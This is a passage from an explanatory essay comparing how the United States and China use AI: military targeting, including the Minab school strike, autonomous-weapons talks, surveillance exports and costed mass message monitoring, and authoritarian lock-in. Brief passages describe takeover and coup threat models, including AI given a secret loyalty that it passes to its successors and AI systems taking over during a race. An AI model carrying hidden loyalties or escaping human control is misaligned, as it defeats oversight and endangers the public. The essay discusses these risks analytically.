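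So the difference between the two countries could shrink even if no American leader abolishes a court or cancels an election. Congress could soon prevent some of this. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that intelligence leaders and the attorney general asked Congress in November 2026 to restore Section 702. Privacy groups want Congress to require a warrant for searches about Americans. If it restores the old version instead, agencies will be able to use far more capable AI on Americans' messages under rules that date mostly from 2008.

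## How do the two countries use AI in war and abroad?

American courts and voters protect foreigners much less than they protect Americans, so people outside both countries have good reason to look at what each government does abroad. Most of the evidence from war is about the United States, which used AI to choose targets in a large war this year. China has not fought a large war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, so outsiders know about its army's AI mainly from the army's journals and procurement notices.

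### What the Chinese army wants to buy

Chinese strategists divide the modernisation of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) into three overlapping phases. The PLA first acquired modern tanks, ships and aircraft, then began to connect them through digital networks. In the third phase, "intelligentized" warfare, the strategists want AI to find targets, steer unmanned vehicles and help commanders decide faster than the enemy.

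The Decoder describes a study by three CSET researchers who analysed thousands of PLA procurement requests from a three-year period. They found the PLA testing AI for unmanned combat vehicles, ship tracking, cyber defence and deepfake disinformation. Its interest in AI dates back to at least 2020. CSET found 343 AI-related contracts in a sample of more than 66,000 procurement records from that year, or about one in 200.

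Some newer requests name commercial models. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found dozens of PLA tenders over six months for tools built on DeepSeek. These are a tiny share of the notices on the army's procurement site, which posts about 25,000 a day. According to Taiwan News, Reuters counted only about a dozen such tenders in 2025, for projects that included robot dogs that operate in packs and drone swarms that track targets by themselves. CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* also reports requests for models from Alibaba and iFlytek.

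Like police tenders, these requests show that somebody wanted a product, but not that a company delivered it, that it worked or that soldiers use it. Corruption widens the gap between what the army orders and what it gets, and the Party has purged more than 100 senior officers, many in cases linked to procurement. Tenders can also understate how much the army uses AI, because it doesn't advertise its most secret purchases.

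A tender that names DeepSeek is also weak evidence about the company, because anyone can download its models and use them without its agreement or knowledge. Most of the winning bidders were other private firms. One of the biggest contracts went to 100 Trust, a company in Shanxi province that builds its equipment mainly around Huawei chips.

Chinese officers disagree about how useful the models are. Cheung and Lau cite researchers at an artillery academy who think DeepSeek's R1 is too large for small drones. DeepSeek's V3 fits better, but it reasons less deeply and has sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. Other military writers worry that officers won't be able to tell why a model recommended a strike, or who is responsible for it. Cheung and Lau consider the army's adoption of DeepSeek "nascent". In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the political scientist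 Jeffrey Ding argues that China lags well behind the United States in sharing technology between civilian industry and the military, although Western officials often assume the opposite.

### Maven and the war on Iran

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to pick out possible militant hideouts in drone footage. Palantir has since turned it into the Maven Smart System, which combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). An officer selects a target on the screen, and Maven suggests which unit should attack it, with what weapons and from which direction.

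In late 2024 the Pentagon added Anthropic's Claude to Maven. Commanders could then ask for a list of missile batteries, for example, ranked by importance, and get a new list within minutes of a strike. Claude was still part of the system when the Iran war began on February 28, 2026, a day after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using it. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) notes that it is unclear exactly how American forces used Maven in Iran. NATO has its own version of the system.

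The White House said that American forces hit more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day, and that all of them were legitimate. The military reportedly wants to reach 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). Many officers can work at once, so each might have longer than that, but careful checking reduces the system's main advantage, which is speed. People also tend to stop checking a machine that is usually right, which psychologists call automation bias.

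On the first morning of the war, a missile destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 deaths, including scores of children. American officials told *The New York Times* that a military investigation had found the United States responsible. The school had once been part of a military base. According to the preliminary findings, as summarised by Futurism, officers at US Central Command worked out the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

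AI's role in the strike is disputed. Klare writes that Central Command's preliminary assessment found the school had been put on an AI-generated target list without enough human supervision. But officials told the *Times* that new technology was probably not to blame and called the strike "human error in wartime". An analysis in heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* also concluded that a chatbot such as Claude had apparently not been decisive. The officials have an interest in clearing a system they rely on, and outsiders can't check their account. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* reports that five months after the strike, the Pentagon had neither accepted responsibility nor released its findings.

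These accounts may be compatible. If a database listed the school as a military building, an analyst could have made the same mistake without AI. AI could still have contributed by producing targets faster than people could check them. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets that day, and checking recent satellite images of the building might have shown that it was a school. Blaming the software wouldn't necessarily excuse anyone. Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* explains that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of a war crime.

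The Chinese public would probably learn less about its military's mistakes, though we can't tell from this evidence whether China would choose its targets more carefully. After a deadly fight with Indian troops in the Himalayas in June 2020, Beijing waited eight months to announce that four of its soldiers had died. A court then jailed the blogger Qiu Ziming for suggesting that the real number was higher. American reporters got officials to talk about the Minab strike within two weeks. That may help prevent another, although so far nobody is known to have been punished for this one.

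### Promises about human control

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement includes no way to check compliance, and it covers only the decision itself. If an AI system misread radar data and produced a false warning of incoming missiles, a president who decided to retaliate would still be complying with the statement.

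According to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Donald Trump and Xi went further in Shenzhen in November 2026, agreeing that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, says the agreement covers major strikes and notes that neither government has explained how it would work. Human involvement is an easy standard to meet, since the Pentagon says human officers were involved in the Minab strike.

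The two countries also disagree about which autonomous weapons are unacceptable. In a 2022 paper for the United Nations, China listed five features of such a weapon:

- It is lethal.
- No human controls it at any point in its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills indiscriminately.
- It learns by itself and can exceed what its makers expected.

American policy on autonomous weapons focuses more on compliance with the laws of war than on the degree of autonomy. In 2023 the United States and several allies proposed banning autonomous weapons that could not be used lawfully, such as those designed to attack civilians. A Pentagon directive revised that year requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves the Pentagon to decide what is appropriate.

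Suppose an unmanned boat patrols a strait for a week, identifying enemy warships and sinking them without human approval. If its owner can recall it by radio, it falls outside China's definition, assuming that a weapon must have all five features to be covered. The United States could also accept the boat if it reliably distinguished warships from ferries. China's definition sounds stricter, but it mostly covers weapons that no sensible army would want, because a weapon that an army can't stop is a danger to that army.

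### The Geneva conference

Governments discussed a treaty on autonomous weapons at a UN conference in Geneva from November 16 to 21, 2026. More than 100 countries wanted binding rules, and seven, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiating them within a year. The United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). Any deal needed the agreement of all 128 parties.

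*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft changed on the last night of the talks. Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty. At about 2 a.m., the draft directed countries to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m., the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included the prohibitions. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the countries gave themselves until 2028 for more talks but did not commit to binding rules.

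Løvold blames Washington as well as Moscow for weakening the text, but diplomats quoted by *The Guardian* said the Russians were filibustering while the Americans were looking for wording everyone could accept. Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea also preferred a nonbinding agreement, so this was not a dispute between democracies and autocracies.

According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the *Guardian* report, China was among the countries that said they supported a new protocol or would at least accept one. This stated position put China closer than the United States to the countries that wanted limits. But Beijing risked little by taking it, since Russia was likely to block a treaty anyway and a ban based on China's own definition would cover almost nothing. In 2018 China had supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing them. Its willingness to ban something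 like the unmanned boat would be better evidence of restraint.

### Who buys surveillance AI?

China has a much longer record of selling surveillance technology abroad than of using AI in war. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) identifies 1,636 international sales of surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. It draws on company websites and news reports, and people checked each sale. China made the most sales, with 250, followed by the United States with 215.

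China and the United States differ less in number of deals than in number of customers. Among the 100 largest economies, China sold to 83 and the United States to 57. Their customers also differ politically. This table gives the average number of deals per buying country in that group.

| Buying country | Deals with China | Deals with the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Strong democracy | 1.6 | 2.4 |
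| Weak democracy or autocracy | 2.2 | 0.8 |

China exports many kinds of products in large quantities, so the economists compared surveillance AI with robots, genomic equipment and other advanced products, allowing for distance and the size of each economy. China's advantage over other exporters in the chance of selling to a given country was 47 percentage points larger for surveillance AI than for the other products.

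They then tested whether China sells surveillance AI disproportionately to less democratic countries. Compared with its other advanced exports, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a strong democracy. The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error running from about 2 to 42 points. The equivalent American figure was close to zero.

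Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest, much as Chinese police buy more of it after local protests. Their purchases had not been rising beforehand, and they did not buy more of China's other advanced products in those years. Strong democracies were not more likely to buy surveillance AI during unrest. In the same periods, elections in the buyer countries became less fair in other ways, such as through harassment of the opposition.

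The data come mostly from public announcements, and American companies may be reluctant to announce sales to dictators, though some do. When Beraja and colleagues left American exports out of the comparison, the results hardly changed. They know the price of only about 5% of the deals, so they mostly count deals rather than measure their size. The data also end in 2021, before language models became widely used.

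### Chinese models abroad

Exports of language models differ because much of the product is free. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* reports that in late 2025 DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai were consistently among the ten most-used developers on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models. Users told each other on forums that they didn't care about Tiananmen Square and just wanted a good, cheap model. Most companies use models to answer questions about orders and subscriptions, so they may never notice the censorship.

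Several governments, including those of Canada, Australia and Taiwan, have barred officials from using DeepSeek on government devices, mainly because the company's app sends data to China. Running a downloaded model on a local server avoids this.

American companies have been more welcoming. Microsoft, Google and Amazon quickly offered DeepSeek's R1 on their cloud services, according to ChinaFile, and ChinAI notes that Perplexity lets its subscribers use Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. But in a report called *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a House committee on competition with the CCP accused DeepSeek of stealing from American models, spreading Beijing's propaganda and sending users' data through infrastructure connected to a Chinese military company.

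Downloaded models can still be a security risk, because nobody can inspect a model's weights well enough to rule out hidden behaviour. In 2025 the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 was more likely to write insecure code when a request mentioned a subject such as Tibet. The company suspected this was a side effect of political training and had no evidence of sabotage. This risk is a good reason to keep the models out of sensitive systems, but it is not evidence that American businesses are absorbing the Party's values.

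Open models may have more political influence in poorer countries. In *China's Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power*, Gardels quotes the computer scientist Andrew Ng as saying that Africans have adopted DeepSeek and a few other Chinese models far more widely than American ones. Ng thinks this gives China the kind of influence that Hollywood gave the United States, because a model's answer about Tiananmen reflects the values of the country that built it.

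Ng also thinks Washington helped. In 2026 the White House temporarily cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5, which reminded other governments that it could do so again. Beijing can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. A Kenyan company that runs Qwen on its own machines therefore depends less on Beijing than it would on Washington if it used an American model over the internet. However, the company's users may get Beijing's version of Chinese history.

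### Beijing's proposals for governing AI

China is also trying to shape the international rules for AI. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) lists three main proposals: the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, a 2024 plan to help developing countries build up their AI, and a 2025 action plan. With the action plan, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, which China wanted to base in Shanghai.

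Much of the 2023 initiative could appear in a European document, including its support for privacy, fairness and human control. It also says that companies supplying AI to another country should respect that country's sovereignty and strictly follow its laws, and it opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in a country's "social systems". A government could cite those passages to make a foreign chatbot hide the crimes of the government's own president. Germany could cite the same principle when it requires American companies to remove Holocaust denial.

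Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that China wants other countries' AI rules to mirror the CCP's authoritarian norms. Wong and Fedasiuk argue similarly, pointing out that Chinese safety benchmarks test whether models give acceptable answers about territory and history. They also worry that rules modelled on China's would make it easier for Chinese companies to sell abroad and harder for American ones.

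There is little evidence that other governments have changed their laws because of China's proposals. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two AI resolutions without a vote, first an American one on safe AI and a few months later a Chinese one on helping poorer countries with AI. Countries that want datacenters and training may support China's proposals without caring about its ideas on censorship. The Trump administration has made that support easier by talking about dominance and showing little interest in UN rules for AI.

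### Does Chinese technology spread authoritarian rule?

*China Is Exporting Its AI Surveillance State*, a Project Syndicate article by the economists who did the trade study, argues that China's growing trade with developing countries appears to be making those countries less liberal. People once expected the internet to make countries more liberal. In 2000 Bill Clinton joked that China's attempt to control the internet was like trying to nail Jell-O to the wall, but China succeeded in controlling it.

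American officials believed that the internet would bring democracy wherever it went, but it failed to liberate China, Russia or Iran. In *Crouching Tiger, Hidden Agenda?*, a 2023 paper on internet standards, Yoo and Mueller think that fears about Chinese technology repeat that error. By the same reasoning, Chinese internet technology should not bring repression to a country whose government has not "already embraced authoritarianism". Ding applies their argument to AI and criticises Anthropic for assuming that China would entrench repression around the world if it were close to the AI frontier.

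The objection is strong against the idea that technology alone changes a country's politics. Beraja and colleagues found no decline in the quality of elections when strong democracies imported Chinese surveillance AI. *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, Carter and Carter's study of Huawei, found that the effect of the company's technology on digital repression depended on a country's existing political institutions. *Democratization, state capacity and developmental correlates of international artificial intelligence trade* (Ünver and Ertan, 2024) found that imports of Chinese AI and other high technology between 2010 and 2020 were not associated with democratic decline.

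It works less well against the narrower claim that Chinese technology makes repression easier for governments that already want it. Dissidents benefited from many of the internet's thousands of uses, but a police facial-recognition network is much more useful to the police than to the people they are looking for. Governments also buy more of these systems from China in years of political unrest, which they would have little reason to do if they wanted them only to catch thieves.

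The study by Ünver and Ertan doesn't rule this out, because it covers a broader range of technology and a government can use cameras to stay in power without its democracy score falling, especially if the score was already low. But the trade study can't prove that the cameras worked, because a government that is cracking down may buy cameras, arrest opponents and rig an election at the same time, and the last two don't require AI.

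Uganda is a clear case of a buyer using the technology against political opponents. In November 2020 its security forces killed dozens of people during protests over the arrest of Bobi Wine, a singer who was running for president. The police then said they were using their Huawei-supplied camera network to track down suspects. The cameras made protesters easier to find, although Uganda was already authoritarian under President Yoweri Museveni, who had been in power since 1986. Museveni might have bought a similar system elsewhere, since American and Israeli companies also sell to autocracies, but with fewer sellers he would probably have had to pay more or accept a worse one.

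## Would more capable AI make Chinese rule harsher or milder?

Uganda's cameras could help find protesters, but police officers still had to arrest them. More capable AI could free China's rulers from relying on human enforcers and make their power much harder to end. It could also make them feel safer, and some people think a government with less to fear would be less cruel. The evidence for both views comes mainly from history and some arithmetic.

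### Officials who refuse

In 2017 Wang Yongzhi, the Party chief of Yarkand county in southern Xinjiang, put about 20,000 people into two new camps, then quietly ordered the release of more than 7,000 inmates. According to internal documents that *The New York Times* published in 2019, Wang worried that locking up so many workers would hurt the local economy and his own chances of promotion. The Party prosecuted him. A computer system that chose the detainees and controlled the gates would not have had Wang's career motive for releasing people.

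Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues in general terms that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, which gives those people some power. If AI surpassed the best human experts and could also run robots, a ruler could replace these people with systems trained to obey one person. Strikes and civil disobedience would achieve little, because the government would no longer need the strikers. Eventually, the ruler could do without even early supporters.

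In China this would threaten senior Party officials as well as the public. In October 1976, a month after Mao Zedong died, his successor Hua Guofeng and a few allies arrested four radical leaders, including Mao's widow, which opened the way for Deng Xiaoping's reforms. They succeeded because the unit that guarded the leadership took their side, and they would have failed if those guards had been programmed to obey Mao's widow.

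Refusals have seldom changed much in China, where the Party found other generals in 1989 and another county chief for Yarkand. But the prospect of refusal can also restrain leaders, who avoid giving orders that they expect people to disobey. Such restraint leaves no record. In Leipzig on October 9, 1989, about 70,000 East Germans marched past security forces who had prepared to stop them. Nobody gave the order to shoot, and the regime collapsed within weeks.

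A more serious objection is that somebody has to train, update and run the AI. A dictator who replaced two million police officers with machines would depend completely on a much smaller group of people. Forethought describes how the head of an AI project could give a system a secret loyalty, which that system then builds into the next generation. Dictators usually protect themselves from coups by dividing their forces among rival agencies, and running all of those agencies on copies of one model would undo that protection. The model might also fail to obey anyone.

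The Party therefore has good reason to hand the use of force over to machines slowly. In September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published a list of the dangers of AI that began with threats to political security. Gardels (2026), in *Why China Will Rule AI*, expects the Party to suppress any challenge from intelligent machines. But even partial automation may make a difference, because a ruler who needs 20,000 reliable people instead of two million can be much more selective.

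### What it would cost to read everyone's messages

Watching people is easier to automate than arresting them because it doesn't require robots. The calculation below estimates the cost of having a language model check every private text message in China. It assumes each user sends 50 messages a day, averaging 30 tokens (words or parts of words) each.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result per day |
|---|---|---|
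| Messages | 1.1 billion users × 50 | 55 billion |
| Text to process | 55 billion × 30 tokens | 1.65 trillion tokens |
| Cost by machine | $0.10 per million tokens | $165,000 |
| Human readers needed instead | Five seconds a message, eight-hour day | About 9.5 million people |
| False alarms | 0.1% of messages | 55 million |

The number of users is realistic. China had 1.125 billion internet users at the end of 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026), and China Internet Watch's *China internet in 2025* reports that 97.3% of internet users had used messaging apps in June 2025. The price is also close to what companies charge. Alibaba Cloud's *Model inference pricing* lists two of its cheap Qwen models at 0.8 and 0.2 yuan (about $0.11 and $0.03) per million input tokens. DeepakNess' *DeepSeek v4.1 Flash is here with a new price*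 lists DeepSeek's new model at $0.15 off-peak and $0.30 at peak times.

A cost of $165,000 a day comes to about $60 million a year, less than 1% of what Xinjiang alone spent on domestic security in 2017. The true cost would be higher, because a message like "see you on Saturday" can't be interpreted without the messages before it. If each message came with 300 tokens of context and instructions, the cost would rise to about $660 million a year, which the Chinese government could still easily afford.

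China also has enough computing power for this. Gardels quotes Chen as saying that the country's daily AI use exceeds 140 trillion units, apparently tokens. The simple version of the scheme would add about 1% to that, and the version with context about 13%. Export controls on chips would therefore do little to stop China from monitoring text, though analysing video from millions of cameras would take far more computing power.

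The false alarms are a bigger obstacle. If a police officer spent ten minutes on each one, 55 million a day would keep more than 1.1 million officers busy. If one message in a million is something the police want to find, there would be 55,000 such messages a day. Even if the model caught all of them, only about one flag in a thousand would be correct.

A more capable model could screen out false alarms by reviewing each flagged message along with 3,000 tokens of the sender's other conversations. Alibaba's best model costs 12 yuan (about $1.70) per million tokens, so this would cost about $280,000 a day. If it removed 99% of the false alarms, about 11,500 officers could check the rest. It might remove far fewer, because two models trained on similar text can misclassify the same joke.

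Accuracy also matters less to a government that doesn't mind punishing innocent people, as in Xinjiang. Some of the effect would come without arrests, since people who know a machine checks every message will stop writing certain things.

Knowing what people think is not enough to keep a government in power. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees and well over 150,000 informers in a country of 16 million, and knew most of the leading dissidents by name. That did not save the regime once its security forces would not shoot and Moscow would not send troops. Automated reading would protect the Party most if the Party also had force it could rely on.

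### How dictatorships end

The economist Bryan Caplan asked whether a totalitarian government, one that tries to control nearly all of life, could last indefinitely. In extracts published by Econlib (2005), he notes that the main examples were short-lived. Hitler's regime lasted less than 13 years, Soviet killing fell sharply after Stalin died, and Deng let Chinese people return to fairly normal lives after Mao. Caplan suspected that this might have been luck, rather than evidence that such regimes always fail or soften too quickly for anyone to worry about a permanent one.

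| How rule ends or softens | Example | What AI could change | What could still go wrong for the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succession | China after Mao's death in 1976 | Keep the leader alive longer, or hold successors to the leader's aims | A successor could retrain the AI |
| Revolt | Romania, 1989 | Identify organisers before a crowd forms | Anger can spread without organisers |
| Defection | East Germany, 1989 | Replace the soldiers who might refuse | The people who run the machines could defect |
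| Foreign defeat | Germany, 1945 | Strengthen the army | Rival countries have AI too |

The political scientist Milan Svolik studied 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by irregular means between 1946 and 2008, and found that coups by regime insiders had removed about two-thirds of them and popular uprisings about a tenth. AI used to watch generals and Politburo members might therefore protect a leader more than AI used to watch students. It would do less to entrench the system, because most coups replace one dictator with another.

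Caplan thought succession decided how long a totalitarian system lasted, and that any technology that solved the problem of succession would be the greatest technological danger. Xi is 73, has abolished the limit on presidential terms and has not publicly named an heir. In September 2025 a live microphone in Beijing picked up Xi and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and the possibility of living to 150. If AI speeds up medicine as much as its developers hope, old rulers will benefit too.

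AI could also preserve a leader's aims after the leader's death. Mao left behind only writings and followers, and neither could stop Deng from changing course. Forethought warns that people who seize power could keep it indefinitely by having AI systems pursue their goals. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explain how in a 2022 paper on lock-in, a state of affairs that becomes almost impossible to change. A digital system doesn't age, and its owners can store exact copies in many places and compare them to detect drift. If such a system also controlled an army, it could stop later generations from choosing differently.

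The argument is weaker than it sounds, because someone would first have to specify what the leader wanted. After Mao died, Hua's supporters promised to uphold whatever policies Mao had decided on, while Deng's allies used another Maoist slogan, "seek truth from facts", to justify dropping some of them. An AI guardian of Mao's thought would have had to decide which side was right, and whoever could retrain it would have been strongly tempted to decide for it. Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, written by a proponent of the idea that AI could make societies stable for billions of years, calls its own main treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy".

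Other countries make lock-in harder too. Caplan pointed out that a totalitarian state has to keep up with freer rivals, which means letting its future leaders learn about the outside world and perhaps lose their faith in the system. He therefore thought the greatest political danger was movement towards a world government. AI could reduce the need to expose future leaders to the outside world if it did the science that China now does partly by sending students abroad. But a regime that stopped changing would still have to survive competition with other countries. The CCP would probably need a decisive strategic advantage over every other country to rule permanently, but much less to get through its next two or three successions with AI's help.

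Even this may not take advanced technology. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948 and has twice handed power from father to son. One Econlib reader suggested this explanation: most dictators get rid of anyone nearly as ruthless as they are, so a milder person succeeds them, while a family can train a ruthless heir. The CCP has no such dynasty, but it has ruled for 77 years, longer than the Soviet Communist Party did.

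Other countries face this danger too. Forethought thinks that AI could enable a coup in an established democracy, and that a coup in the country at the AI frontier, currently the United States, could give its leaders control of the world.

### Would a secure government relax?

Governments repress their people partly out of fear. In 2025 one supporter of an American lead in AI argued that AI could remove that fear. If superintelligence made it obvious to everyone in China that nobody could overthrow the Party, protests and critical essays would no longer be a threat. If tiny drones could incapacitate anyone who attempted serious violence, the police would have less need to control what people said or thought. The Party might eventually forbid little more than violent rebellion.

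The same writer thought central planning might work tolerably with superintelligent planners, who would at least avoid disasters like the Great Leap Forward, Mao's industrial campaign that led to a famine that killed tens of millions. On this view, the average person could live fairly well under a CCP that dominated the world.

But the writer had doubts about this and expected only "somewhat more personal freedom than exists today". Authoritarian governments have rarely loosened their control even when firmly in power, and free speech may not be worth much if it can never change anything.

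There is some evidence that fear drives repression. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police bought more facial recognition after local unrest, so a calmer China might buy less. Singapore's ruling party, which has won every election since 1959, relies on lawsuits and restrictive laws rather than mass detention. But Singapore's leaders can still lose votes, so they have a reason to keep people content.

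Caplan's 2008 chapter *The totalitarian threat* is evidence against the hypothesis. He writes that governments in Russia, Germany and China killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century but needed only a small part of that brutality to stay in power. Most of it was meant to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants of the state. A government with that aim would have no reason to stop once it felt safe.

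Today's CCP is much less ambitious than Mao's, but it still tries to change people in ways that have little to do with its survival. To slow population growth, it limited most couples to one or two children for more than three decades, and officials forced many women to have abortions or sterilisations. It did this at times when it faced no serious challenge. In Xinjiang, the camps taught Mandarin and loyalty to the Party, and punished ordinary religious practice. The Party fears separatism there, but Uyghurs are less than 1% of China's population and could not have overthrown it. AI would make such campaigns easier to carry out, for example by checking whether parents still taught their children to pray.

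A government that did not fear revolt could also ignore public opinion. The threat of revolution has some effect on dictators' policies, though less than Ludwig von Mises thought. *Mises' democracy–dictatorship equivalence theorem* (Caplan 2008) criticises his claim that the threat forces dictators to adopt the same policies as democracies would. In late 2022, the Chinese government dropped its strict Covid controls within weeks of protests in several cities. The spread of the virus and the weak economy also contributed, but a government that could ignore protest completely would have had one less reason to change course.

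More capable AI would therefore probably affect some people in China very differently from others. Someone who grumbles online but otherwise lives as the Party wants might be safer than today, because a secure government would have less need to punish complaints and a more capable system would make fewer mistakes. A Uyghur parent or an unregistered priest would have more to fear. Nobody could be sure of staying safe, since the Party could change its mind about how people should live and they would have no way to resist.

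### The failed forecast that trade would free China

In the 1990s many Western politicians and scholars expected China to become freer as it grew richer. They reasoned that growth creates a middle class with property to protect and the education to demand a say in government. South Korea seemed to support this theory in June 1987, when students and office workers filled the streets until the military government agreed to direct presidential elections. Taiwan followed within a decade. These politicians and scholars also expected trade to bring foreign contacts and private companies that did not depend on the state, and the internet to bring uncensored news.

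In 1996 the Stanford economist Henry Rowen predicted from China's growth rate that the country would become a democracy around 2015. George W. Bush, campaigning for president in 1999, said that if America traded freely with China, time would be on America's side.

China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and its output per person has since risen more than tenfold in dollars. For a time it became somewhat freer. People gained more choice over where to work and travel, and bloggers exposed corrupt officials. But in 2015, the year named in Rowen's forecast, police detained or questioned about 300 human rights lawyers and activists. In 2025 the American organisation Freedom House gave China nine out of 100 for political rights and civil liberties.

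The internet did not prevent this, partly because fewer people wanted uncensored news than outsiders had assumed. The human rights group HRIC (2026) notes that fewer people have got round the Great Firewall than many advocates had hoped. In an experiment published in 2019, the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave Beijing university students free access to the uncensored internet. Nearly half never used it, and those who did hardly ever read blocked foreign news. But when the researchers used quizzes and small rewards to encourage students to read it for a few months, many kept reading after the rewards stopped.

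This suggests that the answers people get by default matter more than those they could find with some effort. Hundreds of millions of Chinese people now get such answers from chatbots, and the state decides what those chatbots may say about politics.

AI may also break the link between growth and freedom that the theory relied on. South Korea's economy depended on educated workers, who could stop it by refusing to work. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Tom Davidson of Forethought discusses how industrial countries needed informed and empowered citizens to compete, and how AI as capable as people could reverse this. A government that earned most of its income from datacenters would resemble an oil state, which needs little from its people to grow rich and so can give them little in return.

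But people who now predict that AI will make Chinese rule permanent should be careful, because they are making the same kind of forecast as Rowen. Both theories are plausible, but Rowen had two good examples from nearby countries, and AI has not replaced either workers or police in any country. China's politics also changed sharply with its leaders, from Mao to Deng and from Hu Jintao to Xi, in ways that a theory based on technology would not have predicted.

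### Which society would correct its mistakes?

Even a prosperous and fairly gentle China could be worse than a freer one if it made some moral mistake and never corrected it. People in the past accepted slavery and wife-beating. Future generations may find something we do now just as shocking, perhaps the way we farm animals. If machines turn out to have feelings, there will also be many new ways to be cruel.

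Correcting such a mistake usually starts with a few people who seem odd or annoying to everyone else. In 1783 a group of Quakers petitioned the British Parliament to end the slave trade. Parliament did so 24 years later, and in the meantime campaigners could publish pamphlets, organise boycotts and try again after each defeat. In China in 2015, police detained five feminists for 37 days for planning to hand out stickers against sexual harassment on buses and trains. The supporter of an American lead who argued that a secure CCP might relax gave this point more weight. If the right moral views would look strange to everyone alive today, a society that lets people argue for strange views has a better chance of finding them.

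Authoritarian governments can correct mistakes faster than democracies. In 1950 the CCP banned forced marriage and concubinage, and gave women an equal right to divorce. Switzerland, with its free press and frequent referendums, did not let women vote in national elections until 1971. But concentrated power also makes errors harder to correct when the leaders are wrong. In 2004 a group of Chinese demographers asked the government to relax its birth limits, but it did not abandon the one-child policy until 2015.

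One reply to the moral-progress argument is that liberal societies may not stay pluralist. Even without a coup, AI could let like-minded people withdraw into closed communities where machines do the work and children never meet anyone who disagrees with their parents. In that case, an American lead would protect a kind of society that was disappearing anyway. That possibility weakens the case for an American lead more than the case for pluralism, because it gives people a reason to protect pluralism wherever they live.

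Another reply is that the argument is circular. It counts gay rights and votes for women as progress, and liberals naturally find that liberal societies make more of that kind of progress. A conservative Muslim or a strict Confucian might see the same changes as decline.

The CCP, though, has corrected some mistakes too late even by its own standards. In 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, told Mao that the Great Leap Forward was going badly. Mao dismissed him and pressed on, and the famine got worse. In 1981 the Party declared that the Cultural Revolution had done more damage than anything else since 1949, but it had stopped the campaign only after Mao died.

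The circularity remains for questions where people want different things, such as religion, sex and the duties of children. Pluralism leaves those questions open and lets conservative Muslims and Confucians argue against liberal views in public, whereas Chinese police can detain a Muslim for teaching the Quran to children at home.

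## Does a difference in values justify racing?

Even if the CCP would put powerful AI to worse use than a liberal government would, liberal governments might still be wrong to race, because racing could make it more likely that nobody controls the AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, described this danger to the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in September 2025. In his scenario *AI 2027*, competition between the United States and China speeds up development and could end with AI systems taking over.

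Racing here means building more capable AI as fast as possible to lead, with less time for testing. A country can also try to stay ahead by slowing its rival down, which has different drawbacks.

### What racing would have to achieve

A formula with three numbers captures the basic trade-off. Let *r* be the chance of a catastrophe, such as humanity losing control of AI. Let *p* be the chance that a liberal state leads, and *v* the worth of a world led by China, on a scale where a liberal-led world is 1 and a catastrophe is 0. The expected value, or the average outcome weighted by probability, is then:

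(1 − r) × (p + (1 − p) × v)

The first part is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the second is the average worth of the world if we avoid it. Suppose that without racing *r* is 5% and *p* is 70%, and that racing raises them to 10% and 90%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

| Worth of a Chinese-led world (*v*) | Without racing | With racing | Racing wins if its risk of catastrophe is below |
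|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.751 | 0.837 | 19% |
| 0.6 | 0.836 | 0.864 | 13% |
| 0.74 | 0.876 | 0.877 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0.922 | 0.891 | 7% |

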